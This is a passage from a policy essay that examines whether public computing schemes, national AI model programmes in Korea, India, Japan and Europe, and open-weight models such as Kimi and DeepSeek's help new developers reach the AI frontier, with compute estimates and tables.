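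According to Granted, US academics, non-profits and public agencies can apply to use NAIRR, as can start-ups and small firms that already hold a federal grant. The request is three pages long. A trial allocation lasts about three months and a full one about a year. Users must publish their results, so a company can't use NAIRR to build a secret model. In 2024, NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on how much computing applicants could request, but NAIRR has too few chips for reviewers to grant many large requests.

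The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which aims to build a national AI platform for science, involves much larger sums. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that eleven partners had committed $2.4 billion to the mission's consortium. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. Separately, the department offered research teams $293 million and announced the first 278 awards in the summer. Large teams had to include a private partner, and companies were the most common kind of participant.

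At $2 an hour, the $2.4 billion pledged would pay for nearly four training runs the size of Grok-3's. But part of the pledge is software tools rather than computing, and the donors may be valuing their credits at list price. Three of the donors are the leading frontier developers, which have no obvious reason to finance another competitor.

The EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to Nagar and Eaves. Academics, public bodies and companies can all apply for free computing time, though companies must promise to publish their results. In late 2024 the EU launched its AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with help for start-ups and industry. It planned to have 15 by 2026, with nine new machines that would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. The European Commission later planned much larger "gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced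 chips at each site. One site would be enough for a frontier training run if a single developer could use all of it for several months.

Britain's AI Research Resource is smaller, and its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. For *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts about schemes in several countries. They grouped the British scheme with NAIRR as computing meant specifically for AI. They found that most public schemes still mainly serve researchers.

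Several Chinese cities subsidise firms' computing bills. Beijing has committed 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) to firms that offer services built on large models, and *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports similar programmes in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu. Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers for commercial computing may simply subsidise incumbents. Qian and colleagues' economic model shows one way this could happen. Two firms pay the developer of a large AI model to adapt it to their needs, and a subsidy for the adaptation can raise the profits of all three, so money aimed at small AI firms can end up with the large one that supplies them. The economic model assumes there is only one such developer, so it can't show whether a subsidy would attract a second.

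### What an allocation could train

The table converts some of these amounts into training FLOP, assuming 40% utilisation as before. The smallest entry comes from DeltaAI, an Illinois supercomputer that is part of NAIRR. Illinois Computes, which helps the state university's researchers get computing time, sends requests for less than 11,250 H100-hours through the routine application process. That process releases only half of the time at first. NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre, offers AI projects up to 10,000 node-hours in its 2026 call. Each node has four A100 chips, each about a third as fast as an H100.

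For a whole machine, the table uses Horizon, NSF's new flagship in Texas. It has 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and is part of an investment of over $400 million, according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026). I assumed each chip performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second.

The leading developers don't disclose how much compute their current training runs use, so the last column uses Grok-3's training compute of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, from early 2025. If training compute has kept growing about fourfold a year, a frontier run in late 2026 would be roughly ten times larger, and so would every number in that column.

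| Public computing | Training FLOP | Number needed for one Grok-3 run |
|---|---|---|
| Largest routine DeltaAI allocation | 1.6 × 10^22 | 28,000 |
| Largest initial NERSC allocation | 1.8 × 10^22 | 26,000 |
| Beijing's subsidy for one year, at $2 an hour | 1.0 × 10^25 | 45 |
| All of Horizon for 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | 44 |
| All of NAIRR for one year | 4.8 × 10^25 | 10 |
| All of Horizon for one year | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4 |

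The routine allocations are enough to fine-tune someone else's model or train a small one, but they are thousands of times too small to train a model near the frontier.

A team with all of Horizon for a month could do slightly more computing than DeepSeek needed for V4 Pro, which nearly matches GPT-5. So at least one public machine is big enough to train a model some months behind the best. But no AI team is likely to get the whole machine for a month, let alone for the year or so that experiments and failed runs might take.

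### Sharing the machine

TACC, the Texas centre that runs Horizon, designed the machine around eleven scientific software projects in fields such as galaxy formation, earthquakes and particle physics. One physics team expects to need six months on Horizon for a single set of calculations. A team that wanted to train a language model would have to persuade the centre to make all these users wait.

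If NSF split NAIRR's yearly capacity equally among 600 projects, each would get 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/5,800 of the compute used to train Grok-3. Even if NAIRR's budget doubled, each project would get less than 1/2,000. The shares may well shrink. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* reports that the number of researchers who need computing and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

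Even a project given all of NAIRR's computers couldn't use them as one machine. During training, thousands of chips exchange results at every step, which requires very fast links. The federally supported machines have 1,360 H100s spread over five computing centres (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). The largest group, 608 at TACC, would need about 15 months to match V4 Pro's training run.

Users of shared machines also have to queue. A scheduler starts each job when enough chips are free, and academic centres usually stop it after a day or two so that others get a turn. A developer can save a half-trained model and resume later, but the waits between jobs make a long run slow. A 30-day run cut into two-day jobs, with a two-day wait before each, takes 60 days. Jobs that need most of the machine tend to wait longest.

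Finding out why a large run has failed is harder still, because engineers may need hundreds of chips at short notice. DeltaAI has a separate queue for this kind of testing, but ACCESS, the programme that allocates time on DeltaAI, limits each job in that queue to four nodes. DeltaAI also charges projects for the chips they reserve, even if the chips sit idle, so an inexperienced team can use up its allocation while it is still learning.

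A few NAIRR users get much more compute. Granted mentions a "Deep Partnership" track that gives selected teams access to thousands of Blackwell chips. Two thousand of them for two weeks would provide 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of V4 Pro's training run. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* says Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits through the same track in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, the full amount would buy one team about as much compute, but Microsoft reserved the credits for work on drugs, new materials and chip design.

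The rules on commercial use further reduce the pool of applicants. A start-up with private investors but no federal grant can't apply to NAIRR. The larger energy grants that Howell studied had much the same defect. A requirement to publish also deters firms that plan to profit from a secret method, though a developer like DeepSeek, which releases its weights and describes its methods, could probably accept it.

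### What the schemes have produced

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that NAIRR has served more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. Granted's figure of about 900 also includes educators. One team trained a model to identify insects, weeds and plant diseases from a dataset of 134 million captioned images. Another is working on a model to plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer, and a third showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code. All five projects that NSF singles out are at universities or research institutes, and none is trying to build a general-purpose model. NSF calls one of them a "startup allocation", which is its term for a short trial, and the recipient was Cornell University.

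NAIRR's stated goals are research and a trained workforce, so none of this is a failure by its own standards. Some of its resources couldn't have produced a new developer anyway. For example, NSF lists up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models and access to Anthropic's Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. These contributions bring the existing developers new users. Company contributions can also stop at any time, and 2026 slides from the NAIRR Pilot appear to list the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

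Mistral is the best evidence that shared computing can help a developer move towards the frontier. When it released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, for their resources and help. It later trained one of the very large models on Epoch AI's list. But investors had put more than €100 million into Mistral before that release, so it could probably have rented the chips instead.

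Huawei is on the same list, and Nagar and Eaves report that it trained some of its Pangu models on supercomputers at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-run institute in Shenzhen. But Huawei was already an established company with little need of help. It makes its own AI chips, and it and the laboratory lead development of China's national computing grid.

These cases can't show what would have happened without public computing. NSF says many of its teams would have found their research difficult or impossible without access, which is plausible, but it doesn't compare them with similar teams that had none. Howell's comparison of near-winners and near-losers would suit NAIRR quite well, since reviewers decide on requests every month. An evaluator could count the models each group trained and the firms it founded. I know of no study that does this for NAIRR, EuroHPC, the British scheme or the Chinese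 subsidies, and the Genesis awards are too recent for one.

### Where trained researchers go

Public computing could also add frontier developers indirectly, by spreading methods and training people who later start companies, but a list of projects would not show these effects.

There is a weak case that academic research on shared public computing helps entrants by producing new methods. Hyperdimensional argued in 2024 that the top laboratories had already tried most of the ideas that academics were testing, often at a larger scale. If so, the leaders learn little from published academic work. Entrants could gain much more from it because they can't see the leaders' internal results. When academics find something new, the leaders can read about it too, and they have the most compute to apply it.

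Training people is the more promising way for public computing to produce frontier developers, although most of those whom NAIRR trains will never work on a frontier model. Those who are good enough have strong reasons to join an existing leader, which pays more and can offer a graduate student who learned to train models on 32 chips the chance to work with 100,000.

However, some researchers who join a leading company later leave to start a rival. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mistral's came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Experience at a leading company seems to be almost required for starting a rival, presumably because nobody can learn to manage a very large training run anywhere else. So a public computing program whose best students join the leaders may still produce a new competitor, perhaps five or ten years later. By then it would be hard to say how much the public machine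 had contributed, since the leaders also train their own staff.

Testing this would require following the students' careers and comparing them with those of similar students who never had access. NSF reports how many students there were but not where they went. According to Granted, NSF has cut the number of graduate research fellowships it expects to award in its 2027 round from nearly 2,600 to 1,500. If public computing adds competitors mainly through the people it trains, that cut could easily outweigh a modest increase in chips.

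## Have national model programmes produced frontier developers?

National model programmes avoid the main weakness of shared public computing by giving a lot of chips to a few teams. By late 2026 none had produced a frontier developer, unless the term includes developers far behind the leader. South Korea came closest. In August one of its teams was 16 points behind the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the government dropped that team the same month.

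### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's science ministry launched its programme in June 2025. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It planned to compare their models at each stage, drop some teams and give the rest more chips.

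Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in January 2026. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, the ministry then opened one extra place, for which even the two eliminated companies could apply. Motif Technologies, a small start-up, narrowly beat another start-up, Trillion Labs, for the place. Motif received 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips and had until the end of July to train a model.

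In August the ministry scored the four remaining teams out of 100:

- Benchmarks counted for 40 points, of which 25 came from the Artificial Analysis index and 15 from a state agency's tests of Korean, mathematics, safety and other skills.
- Ten outside experts gave up to 35 points for each team's strategy, results and likely effect on Korean industry.
- Users gave up to 25 points, 15 from the heads of 49 AI start-ups and 10 from 185 members of the public.

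The table's totals come from Kim (2026), *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation* ("Dokpamo" is the programme's Korean nickname). Its index scores come from The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). The leading model at the time, a version of Claude Opus, scored 63 on the index.

| Team | Weights in the model (billions) | Index score | Points behind the leader | Contest total |
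|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 688 | 35 | 28 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 250 | 37 | 26 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 750 | 31 | 32 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 314 | 47 | 16 | 65.8 |

The ministry eliminated Motif, which had by far the best index score, and kept LG, which had the worst. Each index point was worth a quarter of a point in the contest, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index gave it only a 4-point advantage, and LG scored about 7 points higher on the other criteria. If the ministry had doubled the weight of the index and changed nothing else, LG would have been eliminated instead.

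The state agency's tests barely distinguished between the teams. The four teams averaged 13.05 out of 15 on them, but only 9.48 out of 25 on the global index.

The ministry had reasons not to rely on the index alone. Someone in the industry had complained that one team tuned its model to the test, although Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation. The ministry also wanted models that Korean companies would use, and *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif did less well on usability. But a contest that gives 60% of its points to experts and users is a poor way to find the firm most likely to reach the frontier. China's shipyard White List had a similar weakness, because it left out many of the most profitable yards.

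Reports on support for the next stage leave some doubt about whether each team gets 1,000 B200 GPUs or all three share them. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026) says each team gets 1,000, and the price supports this. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) cites an official who puts the cost of six months' rental at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. If each team gets 1,000 GPUs, that pays for 4.4 million GPU-hours at just under $7 an hour. If the three teams shared 1,000, the price would be about $20 an hour, which is implausibly high.

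### What counts as a Korean model

The programme required models to be trained from scratch, and a dispute arose in the first round over what that meant. Naver's model interpreted images with a component whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver argued that it had built the core language model itself. The ministry decided that a team could use a published design but had to train the weights itself, and it disqualified Naver, whose score was otherwise high enough to advance.

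Upstage faced a more serious accusation. The head of another start-up claimed that Upstage had derived its model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu, citing similarities between some of the numbers in the two models. Upstage opened its training records to show that it had started from random weights, and the accuser apologised.

After these disputes the ministry tightened its rules. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry raised the points for the criteria covering originality and usability from 10 to 15, and that the experts in the second round also checked each model against a minimum standard of originality. Digital Today says the evaluators who let Motif in were impressed by how many core components it had designed itself.

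Whether the rule makes sense depends on its aim. A team that has to rebuild a component it could have downloaded spends time and compute on work that may not improve its model. But the team learns how to build the component, and can carry on if the foreign supplier stops publishing. The rule also has a large gap, because checking where the weights came from won't detect distillation.

### How far a thousand chips go

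Under the same assumptions as for Horizon's Blackwell chips, 1,000 B200s can do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months. The 768 chips that teams could get in the first half of 2026 can do 1.2 × 10^25 in the same time. Both figures are higher than what DeepSeek needed for V4 Pro, so in theory, a Korean team had enough compute to train a model of that standard, provided it made few mistakes and ran few experiments.

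Compute doesn't explain the differences among the Korean teams very well. LG and Motif could both draw on 768 state-funded chips, yet LG's model was more than twice as large and scored 16 points lower. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) reports LG's research chief as saying that the company had to make its model much larger to compete with the global leaders, and that the modest gains so far are a stage it has to pass through. That may be right, since a team's first very large model often disappoints. If so, LG used much of its grant to learn how to train at that size.

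The number of frontier developers the programme had produced by August depends on how many points behind the leader a developer can be and still count. None qualify with a cut-off of 15 points or less, though Motif is just outside. Three qualify at 30 points, but LG does not. By 31 October, on the newer and harder version of the test, the sixth-best developer in the world was 24 points behind the leader, and no Korean developer ranked above it.

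Motif also fell short of the government's own target, which was 95% of the leaders' performance. Money Today reports that a Korean model would have needed a score above 57 in August to meet it, and Motif had 47. The target rises with every new model from the leaders, as Sutton's theory predicts for an industry that competes on quality. The ministry blamed the changing AI landscape. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, rejected that explanation, writing that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the programme began and that Korea had lacked a strategy.

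### A larger bet on fewer firms

In October the ministry announced a second, much larger programme. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports a planned equity investment of 4.7 trillion won, of which 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. Private investors would have to match the government's investment. The headline of Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) puts spending on the first programme at 200 billion won.

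If each new chip does about 4 × 10^15 operations a second, the cluster could repeat Grok-3's early-2025 training run in eleven months, or in under six if private money doubles the number of chips.

In *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, says that giving firms 1,000 chips each won't get them to the frontier, and that competing on equal terms with American firms is unrealistic. The goal is to come close to China's best open models. At the end of October, the best Chinese developer, Moonshot, was 13 points behind Google. A Korean firm at that level would be a frontier developer by a 15-point cut-off but not by a 10-point one.

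The new programme may also reduce the number of Korean developers trying to reach the frontier. Ryu says that firms and experts agreed on concentrating resources instead of dividing them, and one option is a single company owned jointly by the state and several developers. The firms had an interest in saying so, because it meant much more money, but they are probably right. If so, a government of Korea's size has to choose between several developers well behind the leaders and one somewhat closer.

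The ministry expects to name the two finalists of the first contest in February 2027. They can join the new project or concentrate on models for particular industries. Ryu wants other companies, including start-ups, to have a fair chance, so Motif might return.

The funding is not entirely certain. Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported in September that it would come from a new Future Response Fund. *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026) reported that parliament created the fund on 2 December but cut its spending by 6.4 trillion won. Some of that cut may fall on AI.

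### India, Japan and Europe

Other governments have spent less or spread the money more widely. No developer from India, Japan or continental Europe was in the top six on the 31 October ranking either, so all were at least 24 points behind.

India's programme, the IndiaAI Mission, backs particular models and subsidises computing in general. The government had selected 20 model proposals by August 2026 and approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). An equal split would give each project about 39,000 hours. Together, the approved hours would provide 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if all were on H100s, or 3.4 × 10^25 if all were on B200s. One Grok-3 run would need nearly fourteen times the larger total.

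The Indian models launched so far include two language models from the start-up Sarvam AI (with 30 billion and 105 billion weights), a speech model from Gnani.AI and a video generator from Avataar AI. Eight of the 20 proposals are for small language models, which are not intended to reach the frontier.

Japan's GENIAC programme, which began in 2024, pays part of the computing bill for a new group of developers in each round. In the first round, Preferred Networks trained a 100-billion-weight model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, mainly to improve results in Japanese. This took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. Other recipients had narrower plans. Project summaries from NEDO, the state agency that runs the funding, show the software firm ABEJA giving existing models of up to 50 billion weights further training for business tasks,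 and AIdeaLab building video generators, one of them for anime.

Switzerland's Apertus is an entirely public project. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre trained it on the state-funded Alps machine and released it in September 2025, along with its training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds as much as V4 Pro. In its developers' own tests of language understanding, it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1, which was then fourteen months old. The team deliberately made the task harder by excluding data from websites that objected and by covering more than a thousand languages.

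The EU has funded OpenEuroLLM, in which some twenty universities, companies and computing centres are building open models for European languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, less than the estimated computing cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final training run. In October 2025 the European Commission promised a Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's leading developers together.

In Britain, the start-up Cosine plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) lists BT, HSBC, Lloyds and BAE Systems among the companies that have signed memoranda to help shape it. Cosine calls it a frontier model, but in June the model was still a plan, so it had no scores to compare. One of the company's earlier coding assistants ran on a customised OpenAI model, so training its own model from scratch would make Cosine a new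 entrant.

The table shows these amounts of compute as shares of Grok-3's. Their shares of a frontier run's compute in late 2026 would probably be about a tenth as large.

| Compute | Training FLOP | Share of Grok-3's run |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred Networks' 100-billion-weight model | 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.3% |
| All of Isambard-AI for 30 days | 5.6 × 10^24 | 1.2% |
| Apertus, larger version | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.4% |
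| All of India's approved hours, on H100s | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3% |
| One Korean team's 1,000 chips for six months | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3% |
| Korea's planned 10,000 chips for one year | 5.0 × 10^26 | 110% |

### Would the firms have trained their models anyway?

The large Korean companies would probably have built their models without the national programme. LG presented EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025, before the programme had handed out any chips. A slide by NIA (2025), the state agency that later ran the programme's Korean tests, shows EXAONE 4.0 in 11th place on an Artificial Analysis ranking and Upstage's Solar Pro 2 in 14th. A year later, after the government had spent a good deal of public money, Korea's best model was 10th. Korean developers had to make real progress to hold that position, because everyone else had improved too, but the programme didn't visibly move Korea up the ranking.

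The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs* reports that SK Telecom planned to train its first contest model on its own cluster of more than 1,000 B200 chips, about as many as the state now gives each team. SK Telecom and Naver received no chips in the first stage because the government was renting chips from them for the other teams. SK Telecom's benefits from the programme at that point were training data, publicity and a customer for its data centre.

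Support may still have led these firms to build larger models. LG's EXAONE 4.0 had 32 billion weights, and its August 2026 model has 750 billion. SK Telecom's model grew from 519 billion to 688 billion between rounds. A public contest with a deadline every six months gives a company a reason to risk a larger model than it otherwise would. But developers everywhere were building larger models in those years, so it is hard to credit the programme with much of the increase.

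Motif is the best evidence that these programmes have an effect. It had built models before, but it was a small research company, and renting 768 B200s for half a year at the ministry's prices would have cost more than $20 million. Within months of getting the chips from the state, it had the best model from any country outside the United States and China. It is unclear whether Motif can keep that position without state chips. The ministry says it plans no special help for Motif beyond the programmes open to everyone.

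Trillion Labs narrowly missed the place that Motif won, so the two firms offer a rough comparison. Howell used near-misses of this kind to measure the effect of energy grants. One pair of firms proves little, but if Trillion's next models are far weaker than Motif's, the chips would be a likely reason.

Apertus almost certainly would not exist without public support, because no Swiss university could have bought enough computing power commercially to train it. The same may be true of several Indian and Japanese models. Support seems to matter most to recipients with little money of their own, who are the least able to pay for the next, more expensive model when the grant ends.

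### The home market

Most of these developers sell mainly at home. Upstage's model runs in the Korean web portal Daum, and SK Telecom has used its own in defence work. Firms that lose one state contest can often win another. Money Today reports that Naver became a contractor for a 2 trillion won national data centre after its elimination. Telecompaper's *SKT, KT, Kakao consortia selected for national 'AI for All' project* reports that SK Telecom, KT and Kakao lead the teams that will build a public AI service for all Koreans, with 512 state-funded B200 GPUs.

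The state protects this market less than these contracts suggest. Private customers can buy from anyone, and science minister Bae Kyung-hoon admits that many Korean workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*). Industry and academics now want the government to create early demand for Korean AI as well as pay to develop it, 김 (2026) reports in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*. Guaranteed orders would keep more developers in business, but they would also weaken the pressure to match the best foreign model, because a ministry that has to buy Korean compares only Korean models.

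Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects the same problem inside Korea. Lee predicts that if the new programme produces a frontier-level model, Korean companies and public bodies will use it and ignore the models from the first contest (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

### What governments want from their own models

Distance from the frontier is an unfair measure of some of these programmes. Bae argues that industry often needs a model chosen for its cost, speed, security or suitability for a particular field. A bank or defence ministry may accept a weaker model that it can run on its own machines and that no foreign government can cut off. Speakers of smaller languages may also get better service from a developer that cares about them.

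Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, finds that governments increasingly see dependence on foreign AI as a serious vulnerability. It thinks the market could develop many centres, helped by defence spending and demand for good-enough models. It calls this prospect speculative, and mostly expects smaller countries to gain in applying and spreading AI, which would not add frontier developers.

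A domestic model can also give a government bargaining power. If a foreign supplier raises its prices or attaches political conditions, a country with a usable alternative can refuse. The alternative only has to be good enough for the supplier to take the threat to leave seriously, and the country may never need to switch. A programme could therefore be worth its cost even if few people used its model, which makes usage figures a poor test of this aim.

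Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game*, an analysis produced with the Austrian defence ministry, that middle-sized countries should stop trying to build frontier models because only the United States and China can win that race. Späth recommends that they instead choose which foreign suppliers to depend on and negotiate the terms. This advice relies on open-weight models continuing to catch up with the leaders within months, which Späth doubts will last if the leading firms find better ways to stop others from copying their models.

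## Do open weights help newcomers reach the frontier?

By late 2026, open weights had helped a few developers get within months of the best models, but none had used them to take the lead. Open weights save a newcomer the cost of training its first general-purpose model. Most other costs remain, and the saving matters less as the newcomer approaches the frontier, because by then its own training costs far more than it would have cost to train the model it started from.

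### What a published model gives a newcomer

The simplest way to use open weights is to continue training them. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, this training would take about 4 million GPU-hours and cost about $8 million. A newcomer that starts from the weights saves more than this, because it also avoids the experiments and failed runs that came before the successful one.

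A newcomer can also train its own model on the published model's outputs, a method called distillation. DeepSeek tested this when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, training an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights in two ways. The Alibaba model solved 47% of the problems in an American mathematics competition after training by trial and error, and 73% after training on R1's written solutions instead. Having the published model's weights helps further, because the newcomer can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word. Closed services usually show little more than the words in the model's answer.

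Developers that publish weights often publish their methods too, and a rival can copy a method while training its own model from scratch.

Open models also make experiments cheaper, because a company can start from an existing model instead of training its own. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, wanted to know whether extra training on code would improve a model's results after reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor gave copies of a small open-weight Qwen model three different amounts of extra training and then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards.

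A downloaded model makes a good benchmark because it stays the same, whereas the owner of a closed model can change or withdraw it. Working with open weights also teaches engineers to fine-tune a very large model and run it across many machines, though not to manage the initial training run.

Open weights don't give a newcomer the chips to train models or serve users. They also don't include private data on how people use a product, or training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and software checks the results. The newcomer also still has to find customers.

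Openness may make it slightly easier for newcomers to win customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a firm that builds a product on one developer's model and can later switch to an entrant's. The firm's engineers learn the first model's quirks, which gives the firm a reason to stay. Published tools and settings make switching easier, because the firm can reuse them with the new model. In part of the analysis, the first developer therefore publishes less to keep its customer. This means newcomers can't count on incumbents staying open once openness starts to lose the incumbents business.

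### A code editor built on a Chinese model

Cursor is a well-documented example of a product company that became a model developer by building on open weights. It already had customers and data. For Composer 2, released in March 2026, it compared several base models on its own tests and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights.

Cursor first trained Kimi further on text that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools as the finished product. It also built a benchmark from its engineers' real work. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. A rival could also download Kimi, but it would not have Cursor's simulated sessions or benchmark.

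Cursor's launch post didn't mention Kimi, so anyone counting developers that train from scratch could easily have included Cursor by mistake. A developer found the name in an identifier that Cursor's service returned, and a Cursor vice president then said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base model, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Moonshot said in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership, through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

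By May, Cursor had released Composer 2.5 on the same base. The Decoder reports that Cursor's further training took 85% of the compute. Cursor also announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. The table combines these shares with Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5.

| Model | FLOP in the Kimi base | FLOP added | Share from the base |
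|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 25% |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 15% |
| Larger model with SpaceXAI | 0 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 0% |

Cursor added about as much compute to Composer 2 as one Korean team can get from 1,000 state-funded chips in six months. Cursor's larger model needs over twenty times as much, nearly as much as Grok-3. If Cursor had started it from Kimi, the base would have supplied only 1.5% of the compute. At that size, a free base saves little money, and training from scratch lets a developer choose the design.

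Cursor's specialist coding model, Composer 2.5, ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But Cursor said a lack of compute was holding back its training, and in April it turned to SpaceX for chips.

The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out in July. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* explains that it started from a newly trained base instead of Kimi. It was then trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes it as the company's first model for more than software engineering. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026).

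Cursor got further than any other company that started from someone else's weights, but it joined SpaceXAI, so it didn't add to the number of frontier developers. SpaceXAI was already a frontier developer, or had recently been one, since it was 24 points behind the leader by the end of October. Kimi may still have mattered a good deal, because it let Cursor show that it could train a competitive coding model before it had the chips to do so alone. That probably made Cursor more attractive to SpaceX.

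### DeepSeek and the laboratories that copied its methods

DeepSeek started in 2023 with money and chips from a Chinese hedge fund. Its first language model largely followed the design of Meta's open Llama, but DeepSeek trained the weights itself, so it was a new entrant. DeepSeek's own methods have spread more widely than its weights.

Other developers soon adopted some of DeepSeek's methods, including two from 2024 that reduce costs a newcomer would struggle to pay.

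The first is multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for compressing the information a language model stores about earlier text. The model stores this information so that it doesn't have to process the text again, but with long documents and many users, it fills the chips' memory. Compressing it lets the same chips serve more people. Moonshot used the method in Kimi K2, according to Digital Applied (2026).

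The second, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the others:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Older methods usually trained a second large network to predict the reward and compared each answer's reward with the prediction. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and compute that the second network would need.

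Other researchers then found flaws in GRPO and published corrections, which Cursor used for Composer 2. One flaw is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If three answers earn 0.90 and the fourth earns 0.91, the fourth again has an advantage of 1.73, although it is hardly better than the others. Cursor left out this division and another step that favoured answers of certain lengths. It was able to use both DeepSeek's idea and other researchers' corrections without paying for either.

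Moonshot has progressed the most of the developers that adopted these methods. It already existed when DeepSeek published them, so they can't explain why it entered, but they may explain part of its progress. Training its first K2 model took an estimated 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. By April 2026 Moonshot had overtaken DeepSeek on Epoch AI's index, with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6 against 149.7 for V4 Pro. At the end of October, Moonshot was 13 points behind the leading model on the Artificial Analysis index, and DeepSeek was at least 24 behind.

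By these figures, DeepSeek is a follower despite its influence. Moonshot is also a follower, unless the cut-off for a frontier developer is loose.

daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* credits DeepSeek's R1 with prompting Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent to release open models. All three were large companies already training models, so their releases increased the number of open models without adding a new developer.

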